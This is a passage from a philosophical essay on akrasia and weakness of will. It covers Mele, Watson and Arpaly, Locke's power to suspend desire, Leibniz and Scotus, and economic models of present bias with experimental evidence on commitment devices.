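Tenenbaum nevertheless thinks akrasia is real, and he argues for it with the case of a divorce lawyer. A famous client has told her some risqué stories. She knows that repeating them could end her career and would be unfair to the client, and she has resisted the temptation many times. Then, at a party where everyone is gossiping, she tells one and immediately thinks she has done something tremendously stupid. If she had changed her mind just before telling the story, she would have dropped a stable and well-grounded judgement for reasons she could easily see were bad, then returned to it a moment later, having learned nothing new either time. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and Tenenbaum thinks it much simpler to say that she acted against her judgement.

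This argument shows that a change of mind would not make the lawyer's action rational. It is less conclusive about whether she did change her mind, since people sometimes revise their views irrationally under temptation. As with the teacher, asking her at the time would help. If a friend had stopped her halfway through the story, and she had said that of course she shouldn't be telling it but then finished it, it would be very hard to maintain that she had changed her mind.

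### When wanting and judging come apart

If Sam's case is possible, at least one of Davidson's principles is false. Mele rejects P2. He thinks that people normally reach a better judgement by evaluating the things they desire, but that the strength of a desire does not always match the evaluation. If both claims are true, someone can judge one action better and more strongly desire to do another.

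Suppose the teacher rates grading at 8 and television at 5, but her desire to grade has a strength of 6 and her desire to watch television a strength of 7. She judges grading better but watches television.

Mele says psychologists have found several influences on how strongly a person desires something that need not change her evaluation of it in the same way. A reward is more tempting when it seems close, when she can see it or vividly imagine it, and when she attends to its attractive features. The papers are in a bag in the hall, and the television is on in front of her. Neither fact is a reason to watch, and she may give neither any weight when she judges what would be best, but both can strengthen her desire to watch.

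Akrasia does not always involve a tempting alternative. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that mood, energy and interest affect whether we are motivated to do what we judge good. Tenenbaum discusses accidie, a state in which someone recognises that he can and should do something valuable, but does neither that nor anything else he thinks worthwhile. His example is a depressed man who knows he could go to work and help support his family, but stays in bed. Such a man needn't find bed attractive. His judgement that he should go to work doesn't motivate him enough, which is inconsistent with P2.

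Mele's account raises the question of why we should call an action free if a desire can make someone do it against everything she thinks best. In the extreme case, she is horrified by what she finds herself doing, and she looks like the compulsive hand-washer. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1977 that the weak-willed person is unable to resist, by ruling out other explanations. Suppose a woman judges that she should stop drinking for the night but pours another glass. According to Watson, she can't have chosen not to resist, because she would then have changed her judgement. She can't have decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, since her judgement that she should stop already implied that it was. If she underestimated the effort, she made a mistake, which is a different fault from weakness.

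Mele replies that a person can give up a choice while keeping the judgement behind it. In his example, a boy called Alex agrees to become blood brothers with his friend Bob, which requires each of them to cut his own palm. Alex weighs his dislike of cutting himself against his reasons to go ahead, judges it best to do it at once, and moves the knife towards his hand. When he sees it close to his skin, he stops. He still thinks he should do it, and he is annoyed with himself for chickening out. Soon he tries again without looking, and succeeds.

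The story seems coherent, and it undermines Watson's claim that choosing not to resist always means changing one's judgement. It doesn't quite show that Alex was free to continue the first time. To argue for that, Mele points out that people can usually affect how strong their desires are. Alex can look away, a dieter can picture a slice of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco, and the teacher could think about her students instead of how the film will end. If such methods were available to her and would have worked, her desire to watch was not irresistible.

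Watson could ask why she didn't use them. Mele would presumably say that her desire to use them was also too weak, but the same question then arises about that desire. At some point Mele has no further explanation to give. This is a gap in his account, but being unable to explain why someone didn't do something is a poor reason to conclude that she couldn't. If a call from the head of her school would have had her grading within a minute, it is hard to believe that she couldn't get off the sofa. Watson could answer that the call would give her a new motive, and that she needed one.

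Watson distinguishes weakness from compulsion by reference to normal self-control. A compulsive desire would defeat it, whereas a weak-willed person gives in because she failed to develop or maintain it. We can blame her for that failure, even though she couldn't have resisted at the time. This may be true of someone who gives in every time, but it fits Austin's diner badly, because nothing suggests that a man who calmly helps himself to a second piece of ice cream lacks normal self-control.

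Mele also has to avoid the opposite error of making akrasia as unremarkable as judging a stone the roundest and leaving it on the ground. He can say that the link between judging and wanting is normal but not guaranteed, and that an agent who breaks it is to some degree incoherent. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith replaced P2 with a principle of this kind, on which an agent who judges that she should do something either is motivated to do it or is practically irrational. This principle allows for cases like Sam's and the teacher's, but it makes both of them irrational by definition.

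### Whether akrasia is always irrational

Ancient sophists argued that folly and akrasia together make a virtue. A fool judges that he should do the wrong thing but, because he is akratic, does the right thing instead. Aristotle reported this as a puzzle. Several recent philosophers, including Robert Audi, Alison McIntyre and Nomy Arpaly, take the idea behind it seriously and argue that an agent may be more rational to act against her better judgement if that judgement is bad enough.

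Their best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck judges that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. When he has the chance, he can't bring himself to do it. In making that judgement, Huck gives great weight to a property claim that deserves none and leaves out his affection for Jim.

Tenenbaum doubts that Huck is akratic. Huck did the right thing in response to the right reasons, so we need not insist that he still judged it best to turn Jim in. His words suggest that he did, but his emotions and behaviour are also evidence of what he judged best. The argument about the divorce lawyer doesn't help much here, because it depended on her having formed her judgement on good grounds, and Huck didn't.

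Arpaly's own example is less open to this doubt. Emily has always thought it best to do a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she should persevere. But her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and she is very unlike the students who are thriving. One day she quits on impulse, still thinking that she ought to stay. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally, even though Emily can't make sense of her own action. Arpaly's reason is that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief", and although quitting conflicts with that belief, it fits far more of Emily's other beliefs and desires.

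Emily's quitting shows good sense, rather than luck, only if her feelings respond to her reasons. If she would have been just as restless in any doctoral programme, including one that suited her perfectly, quitting was the right move but not a sign of good sense. If she is restless because chemistry doesn't suit her, and would have been happy in a subject that did, she is responding to a reason she missed when deliberating. McIntyre makes a similar point about people in general, who can be better at responding to reasons than at saying what those reasons are.

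Defenders of the traditional view can grant all of this and still argue that Emily's practical reasoning went wrong, even though she made the right choice. She asked herself what she had most reason to do, concluded that her reasons didn't support quitting, and quit anyway.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The rule that Emily broke forbids judging it best to stay while choosing to leave. She could have followed it by staying, or by deciding that leaving was best and then leaving. The second would have been better than either staying or leaving against her judgement. So a traditionalist can say that Emily was at fault without saying that she should have stayed. And Arpaly doesn't claim that akrasia is faultless. Her book *Unprincipled Virtue* argues that in some cases following one's best judgement would be significantly irrational and acting against it "only trivially so",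 a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes with approval.

They still disagree about how much authority a better judgement has. If it were just another belief, it would be hard to see why anyone should bother to reach one before acting, and Bratman's comparison with judgements of what is chic would apply again. Arpaly could answer that deliberating is worthwhile because it usually makes people more responsive to their reasons, and that when it makes them less responsive, as it did Emily, the resulting judgement deserves no special respect. This seems a good answer to what makes an action rational, but unlike Davidson's principle of continence, it doesn't explain why Emily herself should find her action senseless.

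*acting rationally* (2019) quotes Arpaly asking whether she advises people to act against their best judgements sometimes, and answering "I do not." Nobody could follow such advice, at least knowingly. If a friend persuaded Emily that she should quit, quitting would no longer go against her better judgement. Emily's case also looks just like the teacher's from the inside, since each thinks she is failing to do what she should. An observer who knows that chemistry doesn't suit Emily can tell the cases apart, but Emily can't without revising the judgement she is acting against.

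## Suspending a desire before it moves the will

Emily quit on impulse. If she had waited a week, she might have asked herself why chemistry made her so unhappy and revised her judgement that she ought to stay. The English philosopher John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, argued that people can usually hold back a desire while they examine what they desire. He called this power "the source of all liberty", though it does not appear in his first theory of the will, which he gave up after a friend objected.

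### From the greater good to uneasiness

In the first edition of the *Essay*, published in 1689, Locke held that the apparent greater good always determines the will. By "good" he meant pleasure, or whatever brings it. As Glauser explains the theory in *Locke and the Problem of Weakness of the Will*, an agent's judgement that one good is greater than another causes her to will the action that gets the greater one, provided she can act to get either and is ready to act now. On this theory, as on Socrates', the teacher who keeps watching television must think it will bring her more pleasure than grading.

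The friend was William Molyneux, who complained in 1692 that Locke had blamed all sin on the understanding. Samuel Rickless's *Locke On Freedom*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Molyneux's remark that it seems harsh that "a Man shall be Damn'd, because he understands no better than he does". If a glutton sins only because he overestimates how good a large meal would be, he has made a mistake, and people can't always help their mistakes. Glauser thinks Locke arguably had an answer already, since he held that we have a duty to weigh all the available evidence before we judge. But Locke took the objection seriously and changed the theory in the second edition of 1694.

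Locke came to think that "uneasiness" moves the will. Uneasiness is any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind, and desire is the uneasiness of lacking some absent good. A person usually feels several uneasinesses at once, and the strongest of those she thinks she can remove ordinarily determines what she does. She acts on a judgement that something is good only if she also feels uneasy without it.

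Locke supported this by observing how people behave. A poor man may be fully convinced that comfort is better than poverty, but as long as he is content with poverty, he does nothing to escape it. A drunkard sees that he is losing his health and his money, and admits that they matter far more than a glass of wine or idle talk at the tavern. Between bouts he resolves to stop, but at the usual hour he misses his companions and his drink and returns to the tavern.

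Locke's third case is the Christian who believes that heaven offers infinite, eternal joy. If the greater good in view determined the will, this person would hardly attend to anything else, because even a small chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite pleasure. Yet many believers give most of their attention to other things.

A defender of the first edition could say that these believers don't really believe, or that the poor man thinks comfort isn't worth the work. This may be true of many people, but it is harder to say of the drunkard, who knows the harm drinking does him and regrets it every morning.

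Locke also argued more abstractly that an absent good can't move the will because it doesn't exist yet, whereas uneasiness exists now. I think this argument is much weaker than the example of the drunkard. The drunkard's *judgement* that health is better also exists now, so a defender of the first edition could say that the judgement moves him. Locke answered that a good we merely think about, without wanting it, is an object of "bare unactive speculation". But that is the point in dispute, and only observations like that of the drunkard support it.

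### How far Locke's drunkard is akratic

Glauser finds two reasons in Locke for why people want distant goods so little. Hunger, cold and tiredness keep coming back, and relieving them takes up most of our effort. Also, if every good we lacked made us uneasy in proportion to its size, we would always be miserable, since there is no end to the goods we lack. Some indifference to goods we acknowledge is therefore sensible. Other desires are stronger than their objects merit, either because of passion or because people have learned from fashion and education to crave things like honour and riches.

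In Davidson's terms, Locke rejects the principle that people who judge one option better than another also want it more. He keeps the principle that people do what they want more, except while they are suspending their desires.

This looks like an account of akrasia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as one, but Glauser thinks the akrasia is mild. In letters to the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, Locke wrote that an act of will always follows a judgement that something is "better for here and now". The drunkard at the tavern door must therefore judge that going in is better here and now, though he still ranks health above wine. He acts against his ranking of goods but not against his last judgement about what to do.

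That makes him less like Sam, who said while drinking that it would be best to abstain. Scholars disagree about how to read Locke here. *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia Revisited* (Rickless and Moauro, 2024) defends one interpretation against Matthew Leisinger's criticisms and argues that his alternative has serious problems.

### Holding back, step by step

Locke's new theory did not yet answer Molyneux's objection. People have no more control over how much uneasiness they feel than over how well they understand, so damning a man for his thirst would be just as harsh as damning him for his poor understanding. Locke replied that the strongest uneasiness determines the will "for the most part, but not always", because we can usually stop a desire from leading to action while we consider it.

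Viljanen (2024), in *Locke on Freedom, Moral Agency, and the Space of Reasons*, gives an everyday example. A man is worrying about an unfinished talk he has to give the next day when his neighbour rings and invites him over for beer and a game on television.

1. A desire presses. An evening with the neighbour would relieve his stress.
2. He holds back. He does not say yes, though he still wants to go.
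3. He examines what he wants. He remembers that the neighbour drinks heavily and that the last such evening left him with a hangover.
4. The examination raises a new uneasiness. The thought of being hung over at the conference makes him slightly panicky.
5. The new uneasiness is now the strongest. He declines and finishes the talk.

The second step leaves the desire as strong as before. Glauser points out that suspending a desire only prevents it from causing an act of will, and that once the agent stops suspending it, the strongest desire determines what the agent wills, as usual. The purpose of the pause is to change which desire is strongest.

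That depends on the fourth step, where thinking changes how much someone wants something. Walsh notes in *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire* that it may seem odd for examination to have this effect, and that Locke says little about how it does. Locke does say that repeatedly contemplating an absent good brings it "nearer to our Mind" and gives us some taste for it. Viljanen's speaker shows how this might happen, since a remembered hangover is more vivid than the thought that "drinking is unwise". Locke thought that "due consideration" would correct our tastes in some cases, and practice and custom in most.

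Once Locke added suspension to his account, he could say what the glutton did wrong. The glutton could have stopped to think before he ate, and he didn't. If he had examined the matter as carefully as he could and still got it wrong, he would have done his duty. His fault is "a too hasty choice of his own making", and he is also responsible for the bad judgements and spoiled tastes that follow from it.

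Locke rejected people's claims that they can't govern their passions. He wrote that a man who controls himself in front of a prince can also do so when he is alone. But the prince's presence gives the man a new motive, as a call from the head of her school would give the teacher.

The power also has limits. A man under torture can't suspend his desire for the pain to stop. People also can't always put off willing when deciding whether to go on with what they are doing. If a friend tells a man who is out walking to stop, he will either stop or walk on, and either way he does it because he wills it.

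Someone at rest can postpone deciding whether to act, but the delay may settle the matter anyway. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father is sitting in a chair when his children ask him to get up and make dinner. He is busy and postpones deciding, so he stays in the chair without ever having willed to stay. The teacher could spend her whole evening this way if she kept postponing the decision to start grading. Postponing a decision protects an agent from a bad choice only when doing nothing is the safer course.

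### What moves an agent to suspend

If all willing requires an uneasiness, suspending a desire seems to require one too, and suspension is then just another case of one desire prevailing over the others. If nothing moves the agent to suspend a desire, Locke's account of the will doesn't explain why she does it. Limborch pressed Locke on this in their letters of 1701 and 1702. Walsh adds that if the agent must first raise her uneasiness about acting hastily, she apparently has to suspend her other desires to do so, and the explanation then assumes the suspension it was meant to explain.

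Locke gives some support to the view that a desire causes us to suspend other desires. He says the same necessity that makes us pursue real happiness also makes us suspend and examine particular desires. Someone who wants to be happy, and knows that haste has hurt her before, has a motive to wait.

A desire that is too weak to make someone refuse a drink may still be strong enough to make him wait. This answers the objection that a motive for suspending a desire would fail if it were weaker than that desire, and would hardly be needed for suspension if it were stronger. Suppose the drunkard's thirst has a strength of 7 and his concern for his health a strength of 5. If he has to choose between them now, he drinks. But he might also wait for ten minutes. His impatience at the delay has a strength of only 1, and his worry about acting rashly has a strength of 2, so he waits. While he waits,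 he thinks about his doctor's last warning, his concern for his health rises to 8, and he goes home. He acts on the stronger desire both times, as Locke's rule requires.

This works only if his thirst makes it much harder to give up the wine than to delay briefly. It would not work under torture, because every second of delay is as bad as what the man wants to escape. This fits the limit Locke himself placed on suspension.

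The example explains how suspension can happen, but not why the drunkard is to blame when it doesn't. If his worry about acting rashly had been 0.5 instead of 2, he would have gone straight in, and he did not choose how strong that worry was. Rickless (2023) describes the resulting regress in *Locke on Free Will and Epistemic Responsibility*. The drunkard is at fault for not suspending his thirst only if he is also at fault for not suspending his desire to go ahead without suspending it. The same condition applies to that second failure, and so on, so to be at fault for one drink he would have to be at fault for infinitely many failures to suspend.

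Rickless treats suspension as ordinary freedom of action applied to the act of willing, not as a special kind of freedom. In his view, to suspend is to refrain from willing because one wills to refrain. This makes Locke's definitions consistent. But if we will to refrain, we can ask what moves us to will that, and the regress of blame begins.

Vere Chappell thought that changes Locke made in the fifth edition strongly suggest that an undetermined act of will causes suspension. According to Walsh, he never fully committed himself to this reading and said only that he couldn't rule it out. If it is right, the regress stops at once, since nothing further moves the agent. But Locke would then have made an unannounced exception to his theory at the point where it has to explain responsibility.

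Walsh argues that suspension cannot be an undetermined act because it is a passive power, which needs something to set it off, as a hinge needs a push. Her main evidence is that Locke calls suspension the "source", "hinge" and "inlet" of liberty, and that elsewhere he uses these words mostly for passive things such as the senses. This evidence seems weak to me, because Locke uses "hinge" in only one other passage and, as Walsh acknowledges, also calls God the source of all power. Her better argument is that Locke repeatedly says uneasiness moves the will and never suggests that suspending has a different kind of motive.

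Leisinger (2021) argues in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay* that, for Locke, an agent has liberty only if her judgement determines what she wills, which requires the ability to suspend and examine her desires. Many scholars think that Lockean liberty is only the ability to do an action if one wills to and not to do it if one wills not to. By that standard, a kleptomaniac who steals a necklace may be free, because she would have left it alone if she had willed to, even though she couldn't have stopped herself from willing to take it. Leisinger's reading offers a more attractive idea of freedom and explains why Locke made so much of suspension, but it leaves open what prompts someone with the power to suspend to use it.

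Viljanen does not treat that question as central. On this reading, the freedom Locke cared about lies in the deliberation after the pause, when the agent asks what there is reason to do. She would still have that freedom if contrary desires had caused the pause without her choosing it. I think this is plausible as an account of free deliberation, but Molyneux's question was about people who never deliberate. If the pause simply happens to some people and not to others, the others seem unlucky.

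Viljanen has a partial answer, drawing on Shelley Weinberg's work. The power to suspend comes in degrees, and education and habit can strengthen it. We can therefore blame the drunkard for not training himself, much as Watson blamed the weak-willed for neglecting their self-control. But he would also have needed a motive to begin the training, and his habits trace back to a childhood in which other people were responsible for his education.

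### Leibniz and Duns Scotus

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied to the *Essay* chapter by chapter in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which was ready in 1704 but which he held back because Locke died that year. Locke had argued that once someone thinks of an action in his power, he has to will either to do it or not to do it, because the action must either happen or not. Leibniz answered that an action can fail to happen without anyone deciding against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of the Areopagites, the judges of ancient Athens's highest court, who couldn't decide a difficult case and adjourned it for a hundred years, in effect acquitting the accused without voting to do so.

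Leibniz thought that we can suspend a desire strong enough to move us only if contrary inclinations outweigh it. We can't produce these at will in the moment, he believed, but we can turn our minds to something else. He thought it was hard to remember to do this in the grip of a strong passion, so he advised people to make a habit beforehand of moving from one thought to another.

He also gave a different explanation from Locke's of why a believer might neglect heaven. People often think about distant goods in words alone, he said, much as someone doing algebra works with symbols without picturing what they stand for. Such thoughts are too faint to compete with a drink on the table. This fills a gap in Locke's account by suggesting that examination can raise a desire only if the agent gets past the words and imagines the thing itself.

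The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus had taken the other side some four hundred years before Leibniz. He thought that the will can decline to will even happiness, whereas Locke thought that the desire for happiness always operates and that we can suspend only particular desires while we ask whether they serve it. Scotus distinguished willing something, willing against it, and not willing at all. He held that nobody can will to be miserable for its own sake or reject happiness as such, but that someone thinking of happiness can still refrain from willing it. He connected this with his view that the will has two basic inclinations, one towards the agent's own advantage and one towards justice. The inclination towards justice lets people seek their own advantage less strongly than they otherwise would.

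On Scotus's account, an agent who suspends needs no stronger desire. In the same circumstances, with the same thoughts and inclinations, she could have willed or not. The explanation of why she held back ends with her will. This avoids the regress of blame, because failing to hold back was up to her in the most direct sense. But it doesn't explain why she held back tonight and not last night, when everything else was the same. Locke made a related complaint about philosophers who place liberty in indifference before any judgement, saying that they put it in "a state of darkness". Scotus could fairly reply that his agent has already thought about what she declines to will. Locke would then deny any gap between judging and willing in which she could decline.

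### Waiting as an option with a value

A utility-maximising agent can also wait before she acts. Waiting is one of her options, and she chooses it when it has the highest expected utility.

Suppose the renter falls in love with a flat at the viewing and wants to sign at once. There is a 30 per cent chance that it has serious damp. A dry flat is worth 10 to her, a damp one −15, and walking away 0. Signing now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5, which is better than walking away. But if she waits until tomorrow, she can ask the tenant downstairs, who knows whether the flat is damp and will tell her the truth. She will then sign if it is dry and walk away if it is damp, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The difference of 4.5 is the value of the information.

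In general, if she will learn some signal s before choosing an action a,

value of information = E[max over a of EU(a given s)] − max over a of EU(a),

where E averages over the signals she might get. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is never negative for a maximiser who learns at no cost. She can always ignore the signal and do what she would have done anyway.

Waiting usually carries some risk, since someone else may take the flat overnight. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth 7(1 − q), so she should wait only if q is below about 64 per cent. If a damp flat were still worth 1 to her, she would sign whatever the tenant said, so the answer would be worth nothing and any risk of losing the flat would make waiting a mistake. Locke similarly said that we should examine what we are about to do "as much as the weight of the matter requires", though working out how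 much that is could start the same regress of deliberation that the searching renter faced.

So the value of information explains quite well why haste is often a fault and why it sometimes isn't, but it does not explain how suspension could help the drunkard. He already knows what drinking is doing to his health, so ten minutes' thought will give him no information that should change his choice, and the formula gives those minutes a value of zero. Thinking about what he knows may still save him, because it can make him want his health more. A standard maximiser never needs this help, since by assumption she is already moved by each option exactly as much as she values it.

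Good's result also assumes that the agent will draw the right conclusions from what she learns. The difficulty Rickless raises for Locke here is that our desires can distort our thinking during the pause. The drunkard may spend his ten minutes collecting reasons why tonight is an exception. If he then accepts the invitation he would have refused straight away, stopping to think has made him worse off.

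## Plans and resolutions that give way over time

Locke's drunkard repeatedly resolved to stop drinking but kept going back to the tavern. Economists explain such reversals by the way people discount rewards, giving a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it.

### How discounting can reverse a preference

In the standard model, exponential discounting, a reward worth u that arrives after D days has a present value of

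V = δᴰ × u,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Every extra day of waiting shrinks the value by the same proportion. Suppose δ is 0.6, and an agent can have 6 units of pleasure tomorrow or 9 the day after. Today the 6 is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to her and the 9 is worth 0.36 × 9 = 3.24, so she plans to take the 6. Tomorrow the values will be 6 and 5.4, and she will still take it. She is very impatient, but she never changes her mind.

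Present bias is extra weight on immediate rewards and costs. Economists usually model it by multiplying the value of everything that isn't immediate by a second number, β:

V = u for a reward now, and V = β × δᴰ × u for a later one.

Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, so that the agent multiplies all future rewards by 0.6, however far off they are. Today the 6 is worth 3.6 and the 9 is worth 5.4, so she plans to wait for the 9. Tomorrow the 6 is immediate and has its full value, while the 9 is still worth 5.4, so she takes the 6. With δ at 1, this reversal happens whenever the smaller reward is more than β times the larger.

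Both agents take the 6 tomorrow because 6 is more than 5.4. An observer has to know what they planned today to tell the impatient agent from the one who changed her mind.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people discount future rewards hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward of utility u after a delay of D days has a present value of V = u/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and a reward of 9 is due a day after a reward of 6, then two days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 2 and the larger is worth 2.25. A day later both are worth 3, and on the day itself the smaller is worth 6 and the larger only 4.5. Similarly, a low building in front of a tall one looks shorter from far off and taller from close by, which extends Socrates' comparison with houses.

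Reversals also occur in other models, such as the one in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), where the agent's discount rate varies at random. We can't tell from any of these formulas whether a reversal is akrasia. At each moment the agent takes the option with the highest value V for her then, but V could stand for her judgement of what is best or only for the strength of her desire.

### Foreseeing the reversal

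Some present-biased agents know that they will change their minds, and others don't. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call the first group sophisticated and the second naive, and compare how they behave when they must do something exactly once.

Suppose the teacher has to grade her papers by Thursday, and the job would cause her 5 units of displeasure on Monday, 7 on Tuesday, 10 on Wednesday and 15 on Thursday. Her β is again 0.6. If she is naive, she compares 5 now with 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 tomorrow, and puts the job off, believing she will do it on Tuesday. On Tuesday she compares 7 with 6, and on Wednesday 10 with 9, so she ends up grading on Thursday. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would put the job off on Wednesday. So on Tuesday she compares 7 now with 0.6 × 15 = 9 on Thursday, and grades the papers that day.

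Foresight can also make things worse. If the same numbers are the pleasure she would get from a cheese that ripens through the week, the naive teacher expects to wait until Thursday but eats it on Wednesday, when 10 now beats 0.6 × 15 = 9. The sophisticated teacher knows she would eat it on Wednesday, so on Tuesday she would compare 7 with 0.6 × 10 = 6 and eat it then. She foresees this too, so on Monday she compares 5 with 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and eats the cheese unripe.

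| Teacher | Grades the papers | Eats the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Monday, cost 5 | Thursday, pleasure 15 |
| Present-biased, foresees it | Tuesday, cost 7 | Monday, pleasure 5 |
| Present-biased, doesn't foresee it | Thursday, cost 15 | Wednesday, pleasure 10 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin also find, more generally, that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people more likely to take rewards too soon.

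A sophisticated agent does better if she can use a commitment device, which restricts or penalises her own later choices. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The agent choosing between 6 and 9 would today give up anything less than 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8 units to have someone take the 6 away. An agent who discounts exponentially would never give up anything for this, because she can decline an option she doesn't want. A naive agent wouldn't either, because she expects to wait for the 9.

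### Evidence from savings and from work

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people want such restrictions. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients, using hypothetical questions to find out who was more impatient about the present than about the future. They then offered 710 of these clients, chosen at random, an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings target they had set. The account paid only the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, but 202 clients (28 per cent) opened it. Most of the 202 also bought a savings box to which only the bank had the key, though it was easy to break open.

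After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, an increase of 81 percentage points relative to earlier savings. The average includes people who declined the account, so the savings of those who opened one probably grew by much more.

The survey answers matter more for the theory. Someone's answers may reverse because she is present-biased, but also because she thinks future payments are less certain or because she answered carelessly. Only people who expect to be tempted have a reason to lock their money away. Women whose answers reversed were significantly more likely to open an account, and the effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. This suggests that some of the reversals came from present bias and that the women knew they had it. It is less clear that the lock itself caused the extra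 saving, because clients also named a goal for their money, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped.

In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a survey measure of present bias did not predict which borrowers chose a structured payment plan. Borrowers who would not have chosen the plan still seemed to benefit from it, as naive present-biased people would. However, the estimated benefit was smaller for borrowers whom the survey classed as present-biased than for the rest, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The survey used hypothetical questions, which measure present bias only crudely, so this result counts only modestly against the present-bias explanation.

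Choices about money are also a poor test because people don't have to spend money when they get it. Someone with savings can wait for the larger payment and still go out to dinner tonight. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore had 102 people at Berkeley schedule tedious work over several weeks. Participants transcribed blurry strings of Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers, knowing that only one of all these decisions would count. Everyone who completed the study received $100 at the end, so the decisions affected only when they worked and how many tasks they did.

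In one experiment, participants assigned about 9 per cent more tasks to the earlier date when it was a week away than when it had arrived. They showed almost no present bias about money. Later in the study, the experimenters offered to make participants' advance decisions more likely to count than the ones they would make on the day. When this was free, 59 per cent accepted, mostly people whose earlier choices had shown present bias. Demand disappeared when participants had to pay, perhaps because commitment is worth little to people with a small bias.

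Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and found a similar difference. They estimate β at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for things like food and drink. At a β of 0.75, the agent who planned to wait for the 9 would still wait, because 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 is more than 6. The average bias is therefore real but too weak to produce the reversal in the example, though some people may have a much stronger one.

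Experiments may also understate present bias when each decision has only some chance of counting, as in the Berkeley study. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect.

### Holton's account of weakness of will

A participant who does less work today than she planned last week has changed her plan, but she may not have been weak-willed. Richard Holton calls people weak-willed only when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. A resolution, on his account, is an intention formed to withstand an expected temptation.

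Suppose a woman resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because she expects to feel lazy then. It is reasonable for her to drop the plan if she breaks her leg on Tuesday morning, but she is weak-willed if she stays at home because she feels lazy. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, contrasts such cases with a diner who keeps switching between the soup and the salad. The diner is indecisive, but neither of his intentions was meant to resist temptation.

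Akrasia and weakness of will in Holton's sense can each occur without the other. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) describes a smoker who admits that she shouldn't smoke but never resolves to stop, so she is akratic but has no resolution to break. In Yao's example of the opposite case, a man turns down a second helping of ice cream because he thinks it best not to have one, but his attention keeps returning to the freezer. He remembers that he skipped a helping last week, concludes that he deserves a reward, and eats. If he had resolved to stop at one helping, he is weak-willed by Holton's definition, even though he does what he now judges best.

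### Whether people change their minds before they give in

The man with the ice cream undergoes a judgement shift, since temptation changes his view of what is best. Holton thinks temptation normally works this way. Liberman (2016) explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that, on Holton's view, people often foresee that they will give in. They find it uncomfortable to believe both that they will smoke, for example, and that they shouldn't, and the easiest remedy is to stop believing that they shouldn't.

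If Holton is right, the smoker can't rely on her judgement to keep her from smoking, because temptation has already corrupted it. He thinks she can rely on a resolution, which combines an intention not to smoke with an intention not to reconsider. If she never reopens the question, her judgement can't shift.

Several philosophers have objected that the second intention is just as exposed to temptation as the first. Liberman argues that the temptation to smoke brings with it an equally strong temptation to reconsider the intention not to smoke, which the second intention was supposed to prevent. Temptation makes it seem to the smoker that she has a reason to smoke, and a rational person who sees a reason to do something sees an equally strong reason to take the only rational means to it. While the smoker intends not to smoke, she can't rationally smoke without reconsidering that intention.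 Liberman suggests replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which she thinks temptation can't undermine in the same way.

A second intention can still be useful, even though the argument shows that it gives no guarantee. A smoker who remembers how her last five reconsiderations ended has a reason not to reconsider again, though she may not feel it as a reason to refuse this particular cigarette. Holton himself relies on willpower, which he regards as a skill or faculty that takes effort to use and that overuse can exhaust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists have increasingly questioned the theory that willpower runs down in this way.

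Holton makes the empirical claim that judgement usually shifts, but the discounting experiments can't confirm it. A Berkeley participant who cut her work in the second week may have decided that a lighter day was best, or she may equally have thought the original division better and been unable to face it. The 59 per cent of participants who chose to favour their advance decisions showed what they thought ahead of time, but not what they thought when faced with the Greek letters. The Philippine savers' choice of a locked account is equally ambiguous, because such an account protects against both akrasia and a change of mind.

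Some people may do neither. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro describes weak-willed action as abandoning one's post as a deliberator, so that one acts on inclination without reaching a new judgement. Asking people what they judge best when they are tempted would help to tell these patterns apart, but the question might change what they do, because someone who has to state her judgement halfway through the packet may put the cigarettes away.

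### What people mean by "weakness of will"

Holton also claimed that his account captures the ordinary meaning of "weakness of will". Alfred Mele tested this on students. When he asked them to define it, about 15 per cent mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't do, and only one student mentioned doing something one had decided or resolved not to do. When he offered them both descriptions, 49 per cent chose acting against a belief about what one should do, 33 per cent chose acting against a decision, and 18 per cent thought the two equally accurate or inaccurate.

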